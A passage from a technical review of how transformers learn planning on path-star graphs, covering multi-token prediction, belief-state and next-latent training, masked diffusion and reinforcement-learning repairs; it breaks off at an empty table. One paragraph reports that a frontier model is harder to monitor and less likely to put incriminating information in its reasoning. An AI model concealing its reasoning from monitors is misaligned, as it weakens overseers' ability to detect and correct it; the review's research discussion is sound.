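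*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould, Woodruff and co-authors, gives a broader measure. They tested 14 models on 43 sets of problems without letting them write any reasoning. For each model, they estimated how long a person would need for the problems it solves half the time. This time has doubled about once a year since 2019 and was roughly three minutes for GPT-5.5.

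OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was well above that trend. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, a September 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, puts its time horizon between eight minutes and an hour. The estimate is rough because Astra solved ten of the problem sets almost perfectly. To get a usable curve, the post adds ten imaginary sets of harder problems and assumes that Astra would fail all of them, which one commenter disputes.

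One of the real problem sets is closer to the path-star task. Each question is a chain of up to ten lookups, in which each lookup starts from the result of the previous one. Astra answered all 1,000 questions correctly, and GPT-5.5 got 63% right. Tracing an arm back from the goal is also a chain of lookups, and it takes seven on a path-star graph of depth 8, where GPT-5.4 failed. The two tests differ in format, so Astra's score does not translate directly into a path-star depth, but it casts doubt on whether a ceiling of seven steps still holds for the newest models.

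An informal test by Subramani, in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, suggests the same. To answer one question, a model has to recall which inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in that person's surname, and name the chemical element with that atomic number. Answering immediately, Astra was right every time, and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol was right 30% of the time. When the question described Belgrade only as the national capital farthest downstream on the Danube, Astra's accuracy fell to 70% and Sol's to zero. Subramani estimates that Astra can combine four or five such steps and Sol two or three. The test used only 24 prompts, and a model might sometimes reach an answer without going through every step.

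The architecture may be part of the reason. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes Astra as using looped transformers, which send information through the same layers more than once. This makes it easy to apply one operation repeatedly, as tracing an arm requires. Bachmann and Nagarajan's argument for an exponential search is weakest for a learner biased towards repeating a single subroutine, and Saparov and colleagues had suggested looped transformers as a possible remedy. Subramani also suspects that the loops led to the improvement, but reports that OpenAI attributes it to the model's greater intelligence.

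The safety argument has become weaker for another reason. A limit on internal planning would force a model to write out long plans somewhere, but a monitor also depends on the model writing them openly. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol, has more control over what it writes in its reasoning, and is less likely to include incriminating information there.

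## Training to predict more than the next token

Small transformers learned long searches mainly when their training data included shorter ones. Changing the training objective can have a similar effect. In multi-token prediction, the model predicts several future tokens from each position, some of which are too far ahead to find with a single edge lookup. Teacherless training also includes such distant targets, but it hides the whole correct answer from the input, and most of the models Bachmann and Nagarajan trained this way failed. Later methods keep the correct earlier tokens in the input and add harder targets.

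### One output head for each future token

Gloeckle and colleagues set out the standard form of multi-token prediction in 2024. An output head is the last part of a language model, which turns the network's result at a position into a probability for each token. Their design puts k heads on one shared network. The first head predicts the next token, the second predicts the token after that, and so on. For a sequence of T tokens, training minimises

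L = −(1/T) Σₜ (1/k) Σₘ log Pₘ(xₜ₊ₘ | x₁, …, xₜ)

where t runs over the positions, m runs over the heads from 1 to k, and Pₘ is the probability from head m. With k = 1, this is ordinary next-token training. The model can write its answers with the first head alone.

In the worked example, the answer is 4, 8, 2, 7. After reading 4, the first head must predict 8 and the second must predict 2. 8 is not in the input yet, so the second head can't look up 2 from it and has to trace the path back from the goal. One position later, the first head can still use the cheat to predict 2 from 8. Multi-token prediction therefore doesn't remove the cheat, but it adds targets that the cheat can't predict.

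Huang, Zhou and colleagues tested this design in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*. On graphs with two arms of five nodes, a model trained on next-token prediction stayed at 50% accuracy however much data they used. A model with one extra head reached 100% with 500,000 training examples.

Frydenlund explains such successes by subtask decomposition. A loss on later tokens skips over the neighbouring node, much as hiding that node would, and predicting the rest of the arm from one position is a subtask of predicting it from the previous position. With one extra head and five-node arms, the model trains on only some of these shorter subtasks. At the start node, the extra head must predict the node two steps back from the goal. At the first node after the start, it must predict the node just before the goal, which takes either one step back from the goal or two lookups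 forward. Frydenlund leaves open whether practice at looking forward helps a model learn to work backward.

### Trees, arithmetic and logic puzzles

Huang and colleagues replaced the star with a binary tree to test whether the extra heads help only by avoiding the cheat. Every node on the route before the goal now has two outgoing edges, so looking up the previous node always leaves two candidates. Next-token training improved with more data and larger networks but still did worse than multi-token prediction in most settings, especially when data or network size was limited. They conclude that multi-token prediction has some further advantage.

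The later choices along the route require shorter searches, as in Frydenlund's split trees, which may be why next-token training made any progress. Huang and colleagues add that a large network with enough data might memorise every possible tree, which makes the results with limited data more informative.

They also tried two puzzles that do not involve finding a path. In Countdown, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. From 11, 14, 40 and 97 it can make 19, for example, as (97 − 40) / (14 − 11). In 3-SAT, the model must set variables to true or false so that a list of conditions all hold. The accuracies, in percent, were:

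| Tokens predicted from each position | Countdown | 3-SAT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.3 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 60.4 | 28.2 |
| 3 | 63.2 | 69.5 |
| 4 | 62.1 | 63.1 |
| 5 | 62.8 | 82.8 |
| 6 | 63.2 | 82.0 |
| 7 | 64.9 | 87.5 |

The gain is small on Countdown, where one extra token made almost no difference, but very large on 3-SAT. The 3-SAT puzzles had seven variables and 45 conditions, so few of the 128 possible assignments could satisfy every condition. Once most of the correct values are visible, the remaining ones are much easier to work out. Teacher-forcing therefore probably reveals much of the solution here too, which would explain why targets further ahead help so much.

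In *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2025) found a smaller benefit on Blocksworld. Predicting two tokens raised accuracy from 45.6% to 51.3% with their smallest training set and from 77.9% to 79.3% with their largest. With the largest set, further changes to the part of the network that makes the second prediction brought accuracy to 85.7%. Predicting three tokens was slightly worse than predicting two at every training set size. Their Blocksworld problems all used the same underlying graph, so the model could learn its connections during training instead of reading a new graph each time.

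### How the extra head trains the first layer

Huang and colleagues also analysed mathematically why an extra head helps, using a heavily simplified transformer with two attention layers. Their graph has two arms of three nodes. In one example, the model reads these ten tokens (the bars are only for readability):

```
3 7 | 6 0 | 7 2 | 3 6 | 0 3
```

The first four pairs are edges. The last pair gives the goal, 0, and then the start, 3. The correct path is 3, 6, 0, so at the last position the model has to predict the middle node, 6.

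The first head reads the output of layer 2, and the second head reads the output of layer 1. The second head's target is the token after the middle node, which is the goal. Since the goal is always at position 9, just before the start node, layer 1 can supply it by copying the previous token. The proof assumes that attention in layer 1 depends only on the distance between two positions, so layer 1 learns to copy the previous token at every position.

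This one rule provides both pieces of the solution. The last position holds a copy of the goal, 0, and in the edge "6 0", the position of the 0 holds a copy of 6. Layer 2 then has to find the 0 in the edge list and read out the 6 stored there. It also has to ignore the 0 in the query, which the proof shows it learns to do.

Under next-token training, layer 1 has no head of its own and can learn only through layer 2. At the beginning, layer 2 spreads its attention evenly over all ten positions, so the prediction is an average of whatever layer 1 has collected at each of them. To make 6 more probable, training pushes layer 1 to attend to places where the middle node might be. The middle node is always somewhere in the edge list and never at position 9. The gradient therefore lowers the weight on the previous token and raises the weight on all earlier ones, which is the opposite of what the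 solution needs. (The proof counts the middle node once in the edge list, although it appears there twice. Correcting this doubles the gradients but does not change their signs.)

### How far the proof reaches

In the proof, the two layers learn in separate stages. The second head trains layer 1, which then stays fixed while the first head trains layer 2. In practice, both layers learn at once. The result for next-token training is narrower still. It gives only the direction of the gradient when all the attention weights are zero, so it does not rule out that training could recover from this bad start.

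The simplified model also fails at the easy part of the task. Once it has written 6, it should write 0. But layer 1 still copies the goal to the last position and layer 2 still finds the edge "6 0", so the model writes 6 again. Its loss on this token is large, but the gradient is almost zero, so training does not correct the error.

The arm length is a more serious limit. Bachmann and Nagarajan report that ordinary training is enough for arms of three nodes, and Xu and colleagues' small transformer learned the task with arms of four. So the misdirected gradient alone can't make a standard transformer fail, and the proof does not show why failures begin at longer arms. It does give an example of how an extra target can train a layer that would otherwise get a misleading signal.

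Huang and colleagues looked for the same mechanism in a standard transformer with eight layers and 25 million parameters, trained on one million graphs with five arms of five nodes. Next-token training reached 97% accuracy on the training graphs but only 20%, which is chance level, on new ones. Training the model to predict three tokens from each position gave 100% on both. When choosing the first node, the next-token model attended mainly to the start in its last two layers, while the multi-token model attended mainly to the goal in layers 3 and 4. This fits a model that works backward, but the researchers did not alter the attention to see whether the answer changed.

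### Encoding the future in one vector

Other researchers have tried to make the network summarise the text so far in a vector that is enough to predict the rest. Hu and colleagues call this vector a belief state. Next-token training does little to make a transformer form one, because the transformer can attend to all the earlier text at every later position.

Accurate next-token prediction does not guarantee a belief state. Suppose the only possible texts are ACA and BCB. The second letter is always C, so a perfect next-token predictor can have the same vector after A as after B, and look up the first letter later, when it has to predict the third. Adding separate heads for future tokens does not guarantee a belief state either. Suppose the texts are DAA, DBB, SAB and SBA, where D means that the next two letters are the same and S means that they differ. After either first letter, each later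 letter is equally likely to be A or B. Heads that predict these letters separately can therefore be perfectly accurate even if the vector is the same after D as after S.

Hu and colleagues' Belief State Transformer has two encoders. One reads the beginning of a sequence from left to right, and the other reads the ending from right to left. For every way of removing a middle section, the model predicts the first and last missing tokens. If the beginning stops at xₜ and the ending starts at xₜ₊ₖ, the loss is

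−log P(xₜ₊₁ | F, B) − log P(xₜ₊ₖ₋₁ | F, B)

where F is the vector for the beginning and B is the vector for the ending.

In the worked example, let the beginning be the prompt followed by 4 and the ending be 7, so that the missing tokens are 8 and 2. When the model predicts 2, its output head receives only the two vectors, and the encoder for the ending does not receive the edge list. The vector for the beginning must therefore already contain the information that 2 comes before 7. When the ending is 2 and 7, that vector must also contain the information that 8 comes before 2. A vector that supports all these predictions contains the whole arm, and the model can then use it to predict the first node. To answer new problems, the model keeps the encoder for the beginning and uses an empty ending.

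This training also avoids the difficulty in Hu and colleagues' parity construction, where each backward step depends on only one bit. Because the model gets feedback on each step, it can learn the rule for a single bit instead of having to discover the parity of the whole string at once.

The Belief State Transformer solved the task on all three graph shapes in the study: two arms of five nodes, five arms of five nodes and two arms of 20 nodes. Teacherless training had failed on the last of these even with GPT-2 Large. For each shape, Hu and colleagues trained on eight million graphs with labels from 1 to 50, making 100 passes through them. On the same data, next-token training did no better than guessing, and teacherless training solved only two arms of five nodes. Removing either the encoder for the ending or the prediction of the last missing token reduced the new model's accuracy to chance.

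Hu and colleagues also trained small networks, called probes, to predict future nodes from each model's vectors on graphs with two arms of five nodes. The probes recovered every node of the arm from the Belief State Transformer, but not from the next-token model. They could recover nodes near the goal earlier in training than nodes near the start. Accuracy had risen in the same order when Bachmann and Nagarajan trained GPT-2 Large without a teacher.

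The main drawback is the extra computation during training. The number of pairs of beginnings and endings grows with the square of the sequence length, and the original design needs a second encoder. On short stories, it trained about 15 times more slowly than a standard model. A later version, which shares one set of weights between the encoders and uses 2% of the pairs, was about four times slower than the standard model.

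### Joint prediction

In *Efficient Joint Prediction of Multiple Future Tokens* (2025), Ahn, Lamb and Langford, who had all worked on the Belief State Transformer, looked for a way to get a similar effect with less computation. Their method, joint multi-token prediction, needs no second encoder. It predicts several tokens ahead from a single vector and shows the model the correct tokens in between.

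Revealing those tokens could bring the cheat back. DeepSeek-V3, a large language model from 2024, predicts tokens further ahead with extra transformer layers, which receive the revealed tokens and can attend to the earlier text. On a path-star graph, such a layer could receive 8, find the edge "8 2" and predict 2, so the vector at 4 would not need to contain anything about the route.

Ahn and colleagues prevent this by making the extra predictions with a small attention module that has no access to the prompt and receives only the vector at the current position and the revealed tokens. To predict 2 after 8, the module must get the connection between them from the vector at 4, so the main network has to encode that connection there. The module adds about 0.6 million parameters to a network of 10.7 million, however many tokens it predicts.

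With new graphs in every batch and 50 possible labels, the method solved graphs with two arms of five nodes, two arms of ten nodes and five arms of five nodes. The model predicted far enough ahead to reach the goal from the start. On graphs with seven arms of seven nodes, it had not reached 100% accuracy after 20,000 training steps. Separate heads like those of Gloeckle and colleagues solved only the graphs with two arms of five nodes, and the DeepSeek design also performed poorly.

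Ahn and colleagues argue that separate heads fail because they do not have to capture how future tokens depend on one another, as in the D and S example. This can't fully explain the failure on a path-star graph, because the prompt fixes every node of the answer. Heads that predicted each node correctly would together give the whole arm. The difference must therefore come from how easily training finds the solution.

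Huang and colleagues later solved graphs with five arms of five nodes using separate heads, which also suggests that the design can work. Their heads were simple linear maps, so the shared network had to do the whole search. Ahn and colleagues gave each extra head its own transformer layer, which could do part of the search in place of the shared network. This may explain the difference in results, but the two studies also used different networks and training data.

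### Predicting the next hidden state

*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, by Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, adds the network's own hidden state as a training target. The hidden state is the vector from which the output head predicts the next token. A small additional network predicts the next hidden state from the current one and the correct next token.

In the worked example, the small network receives the hidden state at 4 and the token 8. It must predict the hidden state at 8, from which the output head predicts 2. The small network has no access to the edge list, so the state at 4 must already contain the information that 8 leads to 2. The same argument applies one step later, so the state at 4 must also contain the information that 2 leads to 7.

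Teoh and colleagues prove that if the model predicts both the next token and the next hidden state perfectly, every hidden state is a belief state. Predicting one step ahead is enough, because the model could repeat that step to generate the rest of the sequence. In practice, they often train on several steps to give the model more feedback.

The training loss has three parts: the usual next-token loss, the distance between the predicted and actual hidden states, and a comparison of the token probabilities that the two states produce. The distance loss moves the predicted state towards the actual state, but not the reverse. This helps keep the network from making its states easy to predict by removing information from them. The small network is no longer needed after training, so answering a question takes the same amount of compute as with a standard model.

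On path-star graphs, Teoh and colleagues returned to the original conditions, with a fixed set of 200,000 graphs and 100 possible labels. Next-latent prediction scored close to 100% on two arms of ten nodes, five arms of five nodes and seven arms of seven nodes, across five random starting points. It also greatly improved Mamba's accuracy on five arms of five nodes. The other methods did less well than in their original papers:

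| Method and study | Training graphs | Labels | Solved (d, l) | Not fully solved (d, l) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief State Transformer, Hu and colleagues | 8 million, repeated | 50 | (2, 5), (5, 5), (2, 20) | – |
| Joint prediction, Ahn and colleagues | new in every batch | 50 | (2, 5), (2, 10), (5, 5) | (7, 7) |
| Belief State Transformer, Teoh and colleagues | 200,000, repeated | 100 | (2, 10), (5, 5) | (7, 7) |
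| Next-latent prediction, Teoh and colleagues | 200,000, repeated | 100 | (2, 10), (5, 5), (7, 7) | – |

### Why the other methods do worse on the original data

Teoh and colleagues attribute the drop to the harder data. They write that the earlier studies generated new graphs for every batch. Ahn and colleagues did, but Hu and colleagues' appendix describes a fixed set of eight million graphs, which is still 40 times as many as in the original task.

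As in the original experiments, a small, fixed training set lets a model reduce its loss by memorising. Extra targets do not prevent this, because a model can memorise the later nodes of a training graph as well as the first. Frydenlund's sampled goals likewise worked far less often under conditions close to those of the original experiments.

The larger label pool makes the task harder to learn. A graph with five arms of five nodes has 21 nodes, so a given label appears in 42% of graphs when there are 50 labels and in 21% when there are 100. The model therefore gets half as many examples for learning to match each label. Teoh and colleagues changed the label pool and the number of graphs together, so their results do not show which change mattered more.

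They suggest that next-latent prediction does better because it gets more information from each graph. A token target identifies one correct label, whereas a hidden state is a vector of several hundred numbers that also reflects what comes later. They also argue that methods with token targets remain vulnerable to shortcuts between neighbouring tokens. Both explanations are plausible, but Teoh and colleagues call the evidence for better generalisation inconclusive. Poorly implemented baselines are less of a concern than usual because several of the same Microsoft researchers developed all three methods.

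### Whether path-star graphs are a fair test

Frydenlund's objection to using path-star graphs to compare planning methods also applies to these results, and he names the Belief State Transformer as an example. When Hu and colleagues' baseline with sampled goals failed, they suspected that easy shortcuts had left the gradients inadequate. Frydenlund succeeded with sampled goals, which suggests that the failure was at least partly due to Hu and colleagues' data and settings.

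He also points to a 2024 study by Yin and colleagues, who trained a model to produce special planning tokens before its answer. One of their baselines predicted which nodes were on the correct arm, in any order. It did nearly as well as the new model and solved the task in most cases. If this crude objective works almost as well, a high score on path-star graphs is weak evidence for a more elaborate design.

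The objection is a convincing reason not to rank the methods by these results, which depend heavily on the number of graphs and labels. It is a weaker argument against the finding that a different objective can raise a model's accuracy from chance to near-perfect on the same graphs. Researchers need to test the methods on other tasks to find out whether they help with planning more generally.

Teoh and colleagues compared them on Countdown, with 500,000 training problems and three runs for each method. Next-token training reached 33.1% and the Belief State Transformer 42.3%. The other accuracies, in percent, depended on how many steps the model predicted beyond the next token:

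| Method | 1 extra step | 4 extra steps | 8 extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate heads | 39.2 | 49.7 | 57.3 |
| Joint prediction | 39.0 | 49.4 | 55.0 |
| Next-latent prediction | 54.8 | 57.6 | 58.7 |

Next-latent prediction has a large advantage over separate heads with one extra step, but with eight extra steps it leads by only 1.4 points. On this task, predicting further ahead seems to matter more than the choice of method. The gain from separate heads is also much larger than in Huang and colleagues' version of Countdown, where next-token training already reached 60%, so the size of the benefit depends on the set-up here too.

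The errors resemble the path-star failure. A solution consists of three equations, and most of the false ones were the third. If a model chooses its first two equations badly, it may have no way to reach the target, but it writes the target as the result anyway. With one extra step, the last equation was correct 54.8% of the time under next-latent prediction and at most 42.3% under the other methods.

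### Short stories and web text

Stories are closer to the example Bachmann and Nagarajan had in mind. Teoh and colleagues trained models on TinyStories, a collection of 2.7 million simple synthetic stories. They then froze each model and trained linear probes on its hidden states to predict the tokens 1 to 20 places ahead. For all the methods based on extra token targets, the probes predicted the next token less well than they did for ordinary training. For separate heads and joint prediction, the probes also got rapidly worse at longer distances. Next-latent prediction matched ordinary training on the next token and gave the best predictions far ahead, even when it had trained on only one extra step.

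This shows that the hidden states contain more information about later words. It doesn't show that the model plans its stories better, because some of that information could be about the characters or the topic, which help predict words throughout a story. A test of planning would have to examine the stories themselves.

Hu and colleagues gave two models the beginning and end of 100 TinyStories and had them write the middle. One was the Belief State Transformer, and the other was trained by next-token prediction with the ending placed before the beginning. GPT-4 preferred the Belief State Transformer's version 64% of the time, with a confidence interval from 54% to 74%. The comparison does not isolate the effect of training, because the models also used different search procedures to choose their text. Because both models were given the ending, neither had to plan one.

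Gains on ordinary text have been small so far. Teoh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. Average accuracy across eight standard benchmarks was 58.8% with next-token training and 59.2% with next-latent prediction over two steps. Separate heads and joint prediction made no meaningful difference. All three methods were slightly worse than ordinary training at predicting the next token of web text. The clearest benefit of next-latent prediction was that it made generation up to 3.3 times faster, because its small network can draft several tokens for the main model to check at once. The benchmarks mostly test knowledge, common sense and short inferences, so an improvement in planning might not show up in the scores.

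## Diffusion language models on the same graphs

Multi-token objectives change what a model learns to predict, but the model still writes the first node before the rest of the arm. Diffusion language models can write an answer in any order. On a path-star graph, such a model could start at the goal and work back one edge at a time. Bachmann and Nagarajan had to reverse the answers to impose this order.

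### Masked diffusion

The usual form is masked diffusion. For each training example, the procedure draws a random number τ between 0 and 1 and replaces each answer token with a blank with probability τ. The network reads the prompt, the remaining answer tokens and the blanks, and every position can attend to every other. Training minimises

−(1/τ) Σᵢ log P_θ(rᵢ | x, visible answer tokens)

where i runs over the blanks and x is the prompt. Dividing by τ gives more weight to examples with few blanks, which would otherwise add little to the total.

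To answer a new problem, the model starts with nothing but blanks. It predicts a token for each one, keeps the prediction with the highest score, and repeats the process with that token in place. In the worked example, where the goal is 7, the steps might be:

```
_ _ _ _
4 _ _ _     copy the start from the query
4 _ _ 7     copy the goal from the query
4 _ 2 7     look up the edge "2 7"
4 8 2 7     look up the edge "8 2"
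```

The model fills in 8 last. By then 2 is in place and only one edge ends in 2, so the model no longer has to choose among the branches at 4.

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, explain that masking at a uniformly random rate amounts to training on every possible order of the tokens. In a random order, 2 comes before 8 half the time, so half of the weighted loss on 8 comes from examples in which 2 is visible and one lookup is enough. The cheat still works whenever 8 is visible and 2 is blank, but training also covers the lookup in the direction that leads to the first node.

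On star graphs where guessing gives 50%, Kitouni and colleagues' masked model scored 100%, while their next-token model scored 50%. A next-token model trained on every sequence in both directions did no better, scoring 49%.

### Masked diffusion against next-token training

Trainin and colleagues compared the two methods on the same transformer design, with 12 layers and 21.5 million parameters. The only difference in attention was that the next-token version could not use later tokens. Each model trained on up to 50 million graphs, each used once. An answer counted as correct only if every node was right.

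The next-token models failed when the loss covered only the arm, as in the original task. When Trainin and colleagues also trained the models to predict the edge list and the query, the models scored above 95% on most graph shapes. This is another case of next-token training succeeding with the cheat still available. Frydenlund considers such training invalid because a model can't predict a random graph before reading it. But the edge list is partly predictable. Every node between the start and the end of an arm appears exactly twice, so late in the list a model can narrow down which labels are still to come. Learning to do this may teach it to connect edges that share a node, though Trainin and colleagues don't determine why the added training helped.

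The diffusion models needed much less data. They solved graphs with two arms of 20 nodes, while the next-token model had not converged on two arms of ten nodes after 50 million graphs. Where the next-token models succeeded, their accuracy rose in two jumps, first to 1/d, when they had learned to follow edges, and much later to nearly 100%. The diffusion models went straight from zero to nearly 100% with about as much data as the next-token models needed for the first jump.

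Trainin and colleagues describe the saving in data as exponential. The gap widened on larger graphs, but some next-token runs reached the 50 million limit without converging, so how fast it grows is uncertain. Larger networks needed fewer examples under both methods, but the gap remained. A next-token version of Mamba learned more smoothly than the transformer but still needed more data than diffusion on the more complex graphs.

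They also argue that diffusion models can be shallower. Each backward step takes one lookup regardless of the arm length l, so the number of layers need not grow with l. A model that writes the first node first has to do the whole search in one pass through the network. Both models had 12 layers in the main experiments, so those experiments do not test this claim directly.

### The order of decoding

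Trainin and colleagues recorded when the diffusion model filled in each position. On all the shapes they examined, it worked from the goal towards the start. It had also learned the nodes in this order, as GPT-2 Large did under teacherless training.

The researchers then changed the task to check whether this order explained why the diffusion model needed fewer examples. When both models had to write the arm in reverse, they needed about the same number. When both had to predict only the first node, the diffusion model lost its advantage. It could still attend in both directions, so that ability alone does not explain the advantage. The researchers also tried supplying the first node at test time, and found that both models learned to complete the arm at about the same point in training.

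To test whether the diffusion model was just writing from right to left, Trainin and colleagues built a graph with a junction next to each end of the route. The prompt also named the middle node, from which the route could be followed to either end without any choices. The model solved the task by starting in the middle and working towards both ends, which suggests it first fills in whichever tokens are easiest to determine.

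The most informative test made the trained model write several tokens at once. On two arms of 20 nodes, the results were:

| Tokens per step | Steps needed | Average accuracy per node (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 99.96 |
| 2 | 10 | 99.6 |
| 4 | 5 | 75.6 |
| 8 | 3 | 35.6 |

With four tokens per step, accuracy in the middle of the arm fell to between 45% and 50%, about what guessing between the two arms would give. With eight tokens per step, it fell to about 4%. The model had learned to make short backward steps but could not do the whole search internally. It needed to write down intermediate nodes, much as a next-token model does when it writes the arm in reverse.

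### When one variant has to write forward

Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality*, tested several orders on graphs with five arms of five nodes. They trained the models from scratch on 800,000 graphs, with eight random starting points. Three of the methods divide the answer into blocks of neighbouring tokens:

| Method | Order of writing | Accuracy |
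|---|---|---|
| Next-token training | Left to right | About 20% (chance) |
| Standard masked diffusion | Any order | Close to 100%, but some runs stagnated |
| Block diffusion | Blocks from left to right, any order within a block | Close to 100% |
| Scatter | All blocks together, left to right within each | Close to 100% |
| Jigsaw | Most predictable block first, left to right within it | Poor and unstable |

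Jigsaw chooses the next block by how certain the model is about its tokens, so it can begin near the goal. But within each block, it has to write the leftmost token first. It failed with blocks of four tokens, partly succeeded with blocks of two, and was nearly perfect with single tokens.

The number of lookups required fits this pattern. If the blocks begin at the start node, a block of four contains the start and the next three nodes, and the model must find the first node after the start by going three steps back from the goal. With blocks of two, the hardest prediction takes two steps back, and with single tokens every prediction takes one. Being free to choose a block is of little use if the order inside it forces the model to look ahead. Longer blocks also bring back the cheat, because the model trains on each token within a block with the correct previous token visible.

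Scatter's success is harder to explain because Scatter also generates tokens from left to right within each block. Wang and colleagues suggest that working on all the blocks together lets information from the goal reach the earlier nodes before the model finalizes them.

The variation between runs shows that a model that can fill in nodes in any order may still not find the useful order. Wang and colleagues compare two runs of Scatter on a graph with start 67 and goal 72. Both runs placed these two nodes first. The successful run then placed 9, the node before the goal, and completed the arm 67, 26, 51, 9, 72. The failed run instead guessed 82 as the node after the start and ended with 67, 82, 54, 5, 72, which is not a connected path.

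Wang and colleagues attribute the instability to uniform masking, which spreads training over all orders even though only the backward order is easy. They tried masking the earlier nodes more often, so the model would see the nodes near the goal more often. This model learned faster at first, but one trained with standard masking caught up within 200,000 training steps and ended with higher accuracy.

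### Why Frydenlund's models did not work backward

Frydenlund's iterative models also learned to restore randomly hidden nodes. A model that had learned the task wrote the whole arm in one step as accurately as it did over several, so it must have done the search internally. Frydenlund had expected that the models might instead write the goal first and then follow the edges back. He suspected that they didn't because they were trained on all orders equally, but he did not rule out that the difficulty of the task was the cause.

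Arm length probably explains part of the contrast with Trainin and colleagues. Frydenlund's arms had five nodes, and a network can fit three lookups into its layers. The diffusion model that depended on intermediate steps wrote arms of 20 nodes, which take 18 lookups. But arm length does not explain why Frydenlund's unsuccessful models did not use single lookups instead. Those models trained repeatedly on a fixed set of graphs, and many overfitted, whereas Trainin and colleagues used new graphs throughout. No experiment has varied the data and the arm length separately.

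### Arms of unknown length

All these graphs had arms of a fixed length, so the model knew which position the goal would occupy. *Insertion Language Models* introduced harder sets of star graphs in 2025, in which the arms vary in length and the start is not always at the junction. *A Continuous-Time Markov Chain Framework for Insertion Language Models* (2026) gives these accuracies, in percent:

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
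|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token training | 32.3 | 75.0 | 23.0 |
| Masked diffusion | 100.0 | 36.5 | 21.0 |
| Insertion model | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.1 |

One reason for the drop, according to *Insertion Based Sequence Generation with Learnable Order Dynamics* (2026), is that a masked diffusion model has to put each node in a numbered position. To work backward from the goal, it must therefore know the length of the route before it has traced it. An insertion model adds tokens between those it has already written. In the worked example, it could start with 4 7, insert 2 to get 4 2 7, and then insert 8. *Insertion Language Models* (2025) reports that its model tends to build the route from both ends and leave the junction until late.

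On Frydenlund's account, varying lengths and random masking should both help by providing subtasks. The low scores suggest that subtasks are not always enough when the model can't use its preferred order, although the change of start node may also have made the task harder.

Diffusion's advantage also depends on the kind of problem. Wang and colleagues found that next-token models learned to infer a linear function from examples much more reliably than standard masked diffusion. On Sudoku, where the clues constrain each cell from several directions, diffusion was nearly perfect and next-token models never solved a puzzle. Trainin and colleagues also compared released language models without further training. The diffusion models did better on Sudoku and Countdown. But DiffusionGemma, a diffusion model derived from Google's Gemma 4, did much worse on trip planning, partly because its answers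 were in the wrong format. The released models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of diffusion.

### Removing the cheat or freeing the order

Unlike next-token training, masked diffusion often hides the node that the cheat needs and lets the model choose the order in which it writes. Hiding nodes also creates the subtasks that Frydenlund considers decisive.

Models trained with random masking can learn the task even though the cheat is available much of the time, so removing it is not necessary. On long arms, removing it is not sufficient either. GPT-2 Large with teacherless training failed on graphs with two arms of 20 nodes, which Trainin and colleagues' diffusion model solved. *Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction* (2024) reports a related result on mazes. Its model found the full path less than 4% of the time when it had to predict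 everything to the right of a random point from what came before that point. It did far better with random masking.

Frydenlund's one-step results show that free order is not necessary on short arms. It seems to matter most on long arms, because the diffusion model's accuracy collapsed when it had to write many nodes at once. The test with only the first node as a target removes both the backward order and the subtasks that the other nodes provide, so it can't separate their effects. A cleaner test would train a model with random masking on the whole arm and then make it write from left to right.

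Trainin and colleagues leave open whether diffusion models are better at planning or only better at avoiding the need to plan. Since their model lost its advantage when it had to choose the first node directly, the advantage may also disappear on problems with no easy place to start.

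## Reinforcement learning and written reasoning as repairs

Multi-token objectives and diffusion change how a model learns from the start. But developers usually train language models first on next-token prediction and then with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. A model that learned the cheat in the first stage might therefore unlearn it in the second.

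Bachmann and Nagarajan doubt that anything can repair the model after training, and call the failure of teacher-forcing "a pathology that cannot be solved post-hoc". Their argument is about programs that check and redo answers, but it extends to reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning strengthens what a model already does at least occasionally, so it would seem to have nothing to strengthen in a model that cannot plan.

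### What a reward adds to a guess

A model that guesses often earns rewards on small path-star graphs, since it succeeds on half of those with two arms and a fifth of those with five. If it had to guess the answers to 20 independent yes-or-no questions, it would get them all right about once in a million attempts.

But each reward carries little information. Suppose a correct arm earns 1 and a wrong one earns −0.1, and the model gives the correct first node a probability of p. If the model completes every arm without mistakes, its expected reward is

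J = p − 0.1(1 − p) = 1.1p − 0.1

and the gradient that training follows is

∇J = 1.1 ∇p = 1.1p ∇ log p

Next-token training on the first node follows ∇ log p, so on any one graph the reward changes the weights, on average, in the same direction as the correct label would. In the worked example, a reward for choosing 8 gives no feedback on the steps from 7 to 2 and from 2 to 8. Models trained on the first node alone received the correct label on every graph and still guessed, so frequent rewards are not enough to make the task easy.

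### Five methods on models that cheat

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Q♯*. They trained GPT-2 models on 200,000 graphs by next-token prediction, until the models were almost perfect on those graphs but at chance on new ones. They used GPT-2 small for graphs with five-node arms and the larger GPT-2 medium for graphs with three eight-node arms. They then applied five repair methods, using another 200,000 graphs.

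Three of the methods change the model's weights. REINFORCE samples answers and scores them with the reward values from the calculation above. With a harsher penalty for wrong answers, accuracy fell to zero. DPO learns from pairs of answers, each made up of the correct arm and a wrong arm that the cheating model had produced. It raises the probability of the correct arm relative to the wrong one. RPO is a variant of DPO that also raises the absolute probability of the correct arm.

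The other two methods leave GPT-2 unchanged and train a classifier on the same pairs to predict whether an unfinished answer will turn out to be correct. As GPT-2 writes, the classifier's predictions adjust the probability of each possible next token y:

P(y) ∝ P_ref(y) × exp(Q(y)/η)

P_ref is GPT-2's original probability, and Q(y) is the expected reward if GPT-2 continues from y. A smaller η gives the classifier more influence. This baseline is called controlled decoding. Zhou and colleagues' method, Q♯ (pronounced "Q-sharp"), replaces exp(Q(y)/η) with the average of exp(z/η) over the possible final rewards z.

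The approximate accuracies on new graphs, in percent, were:

| Method | d = 2, l = 5 | d = 5, l = 5 | d = 3, l = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
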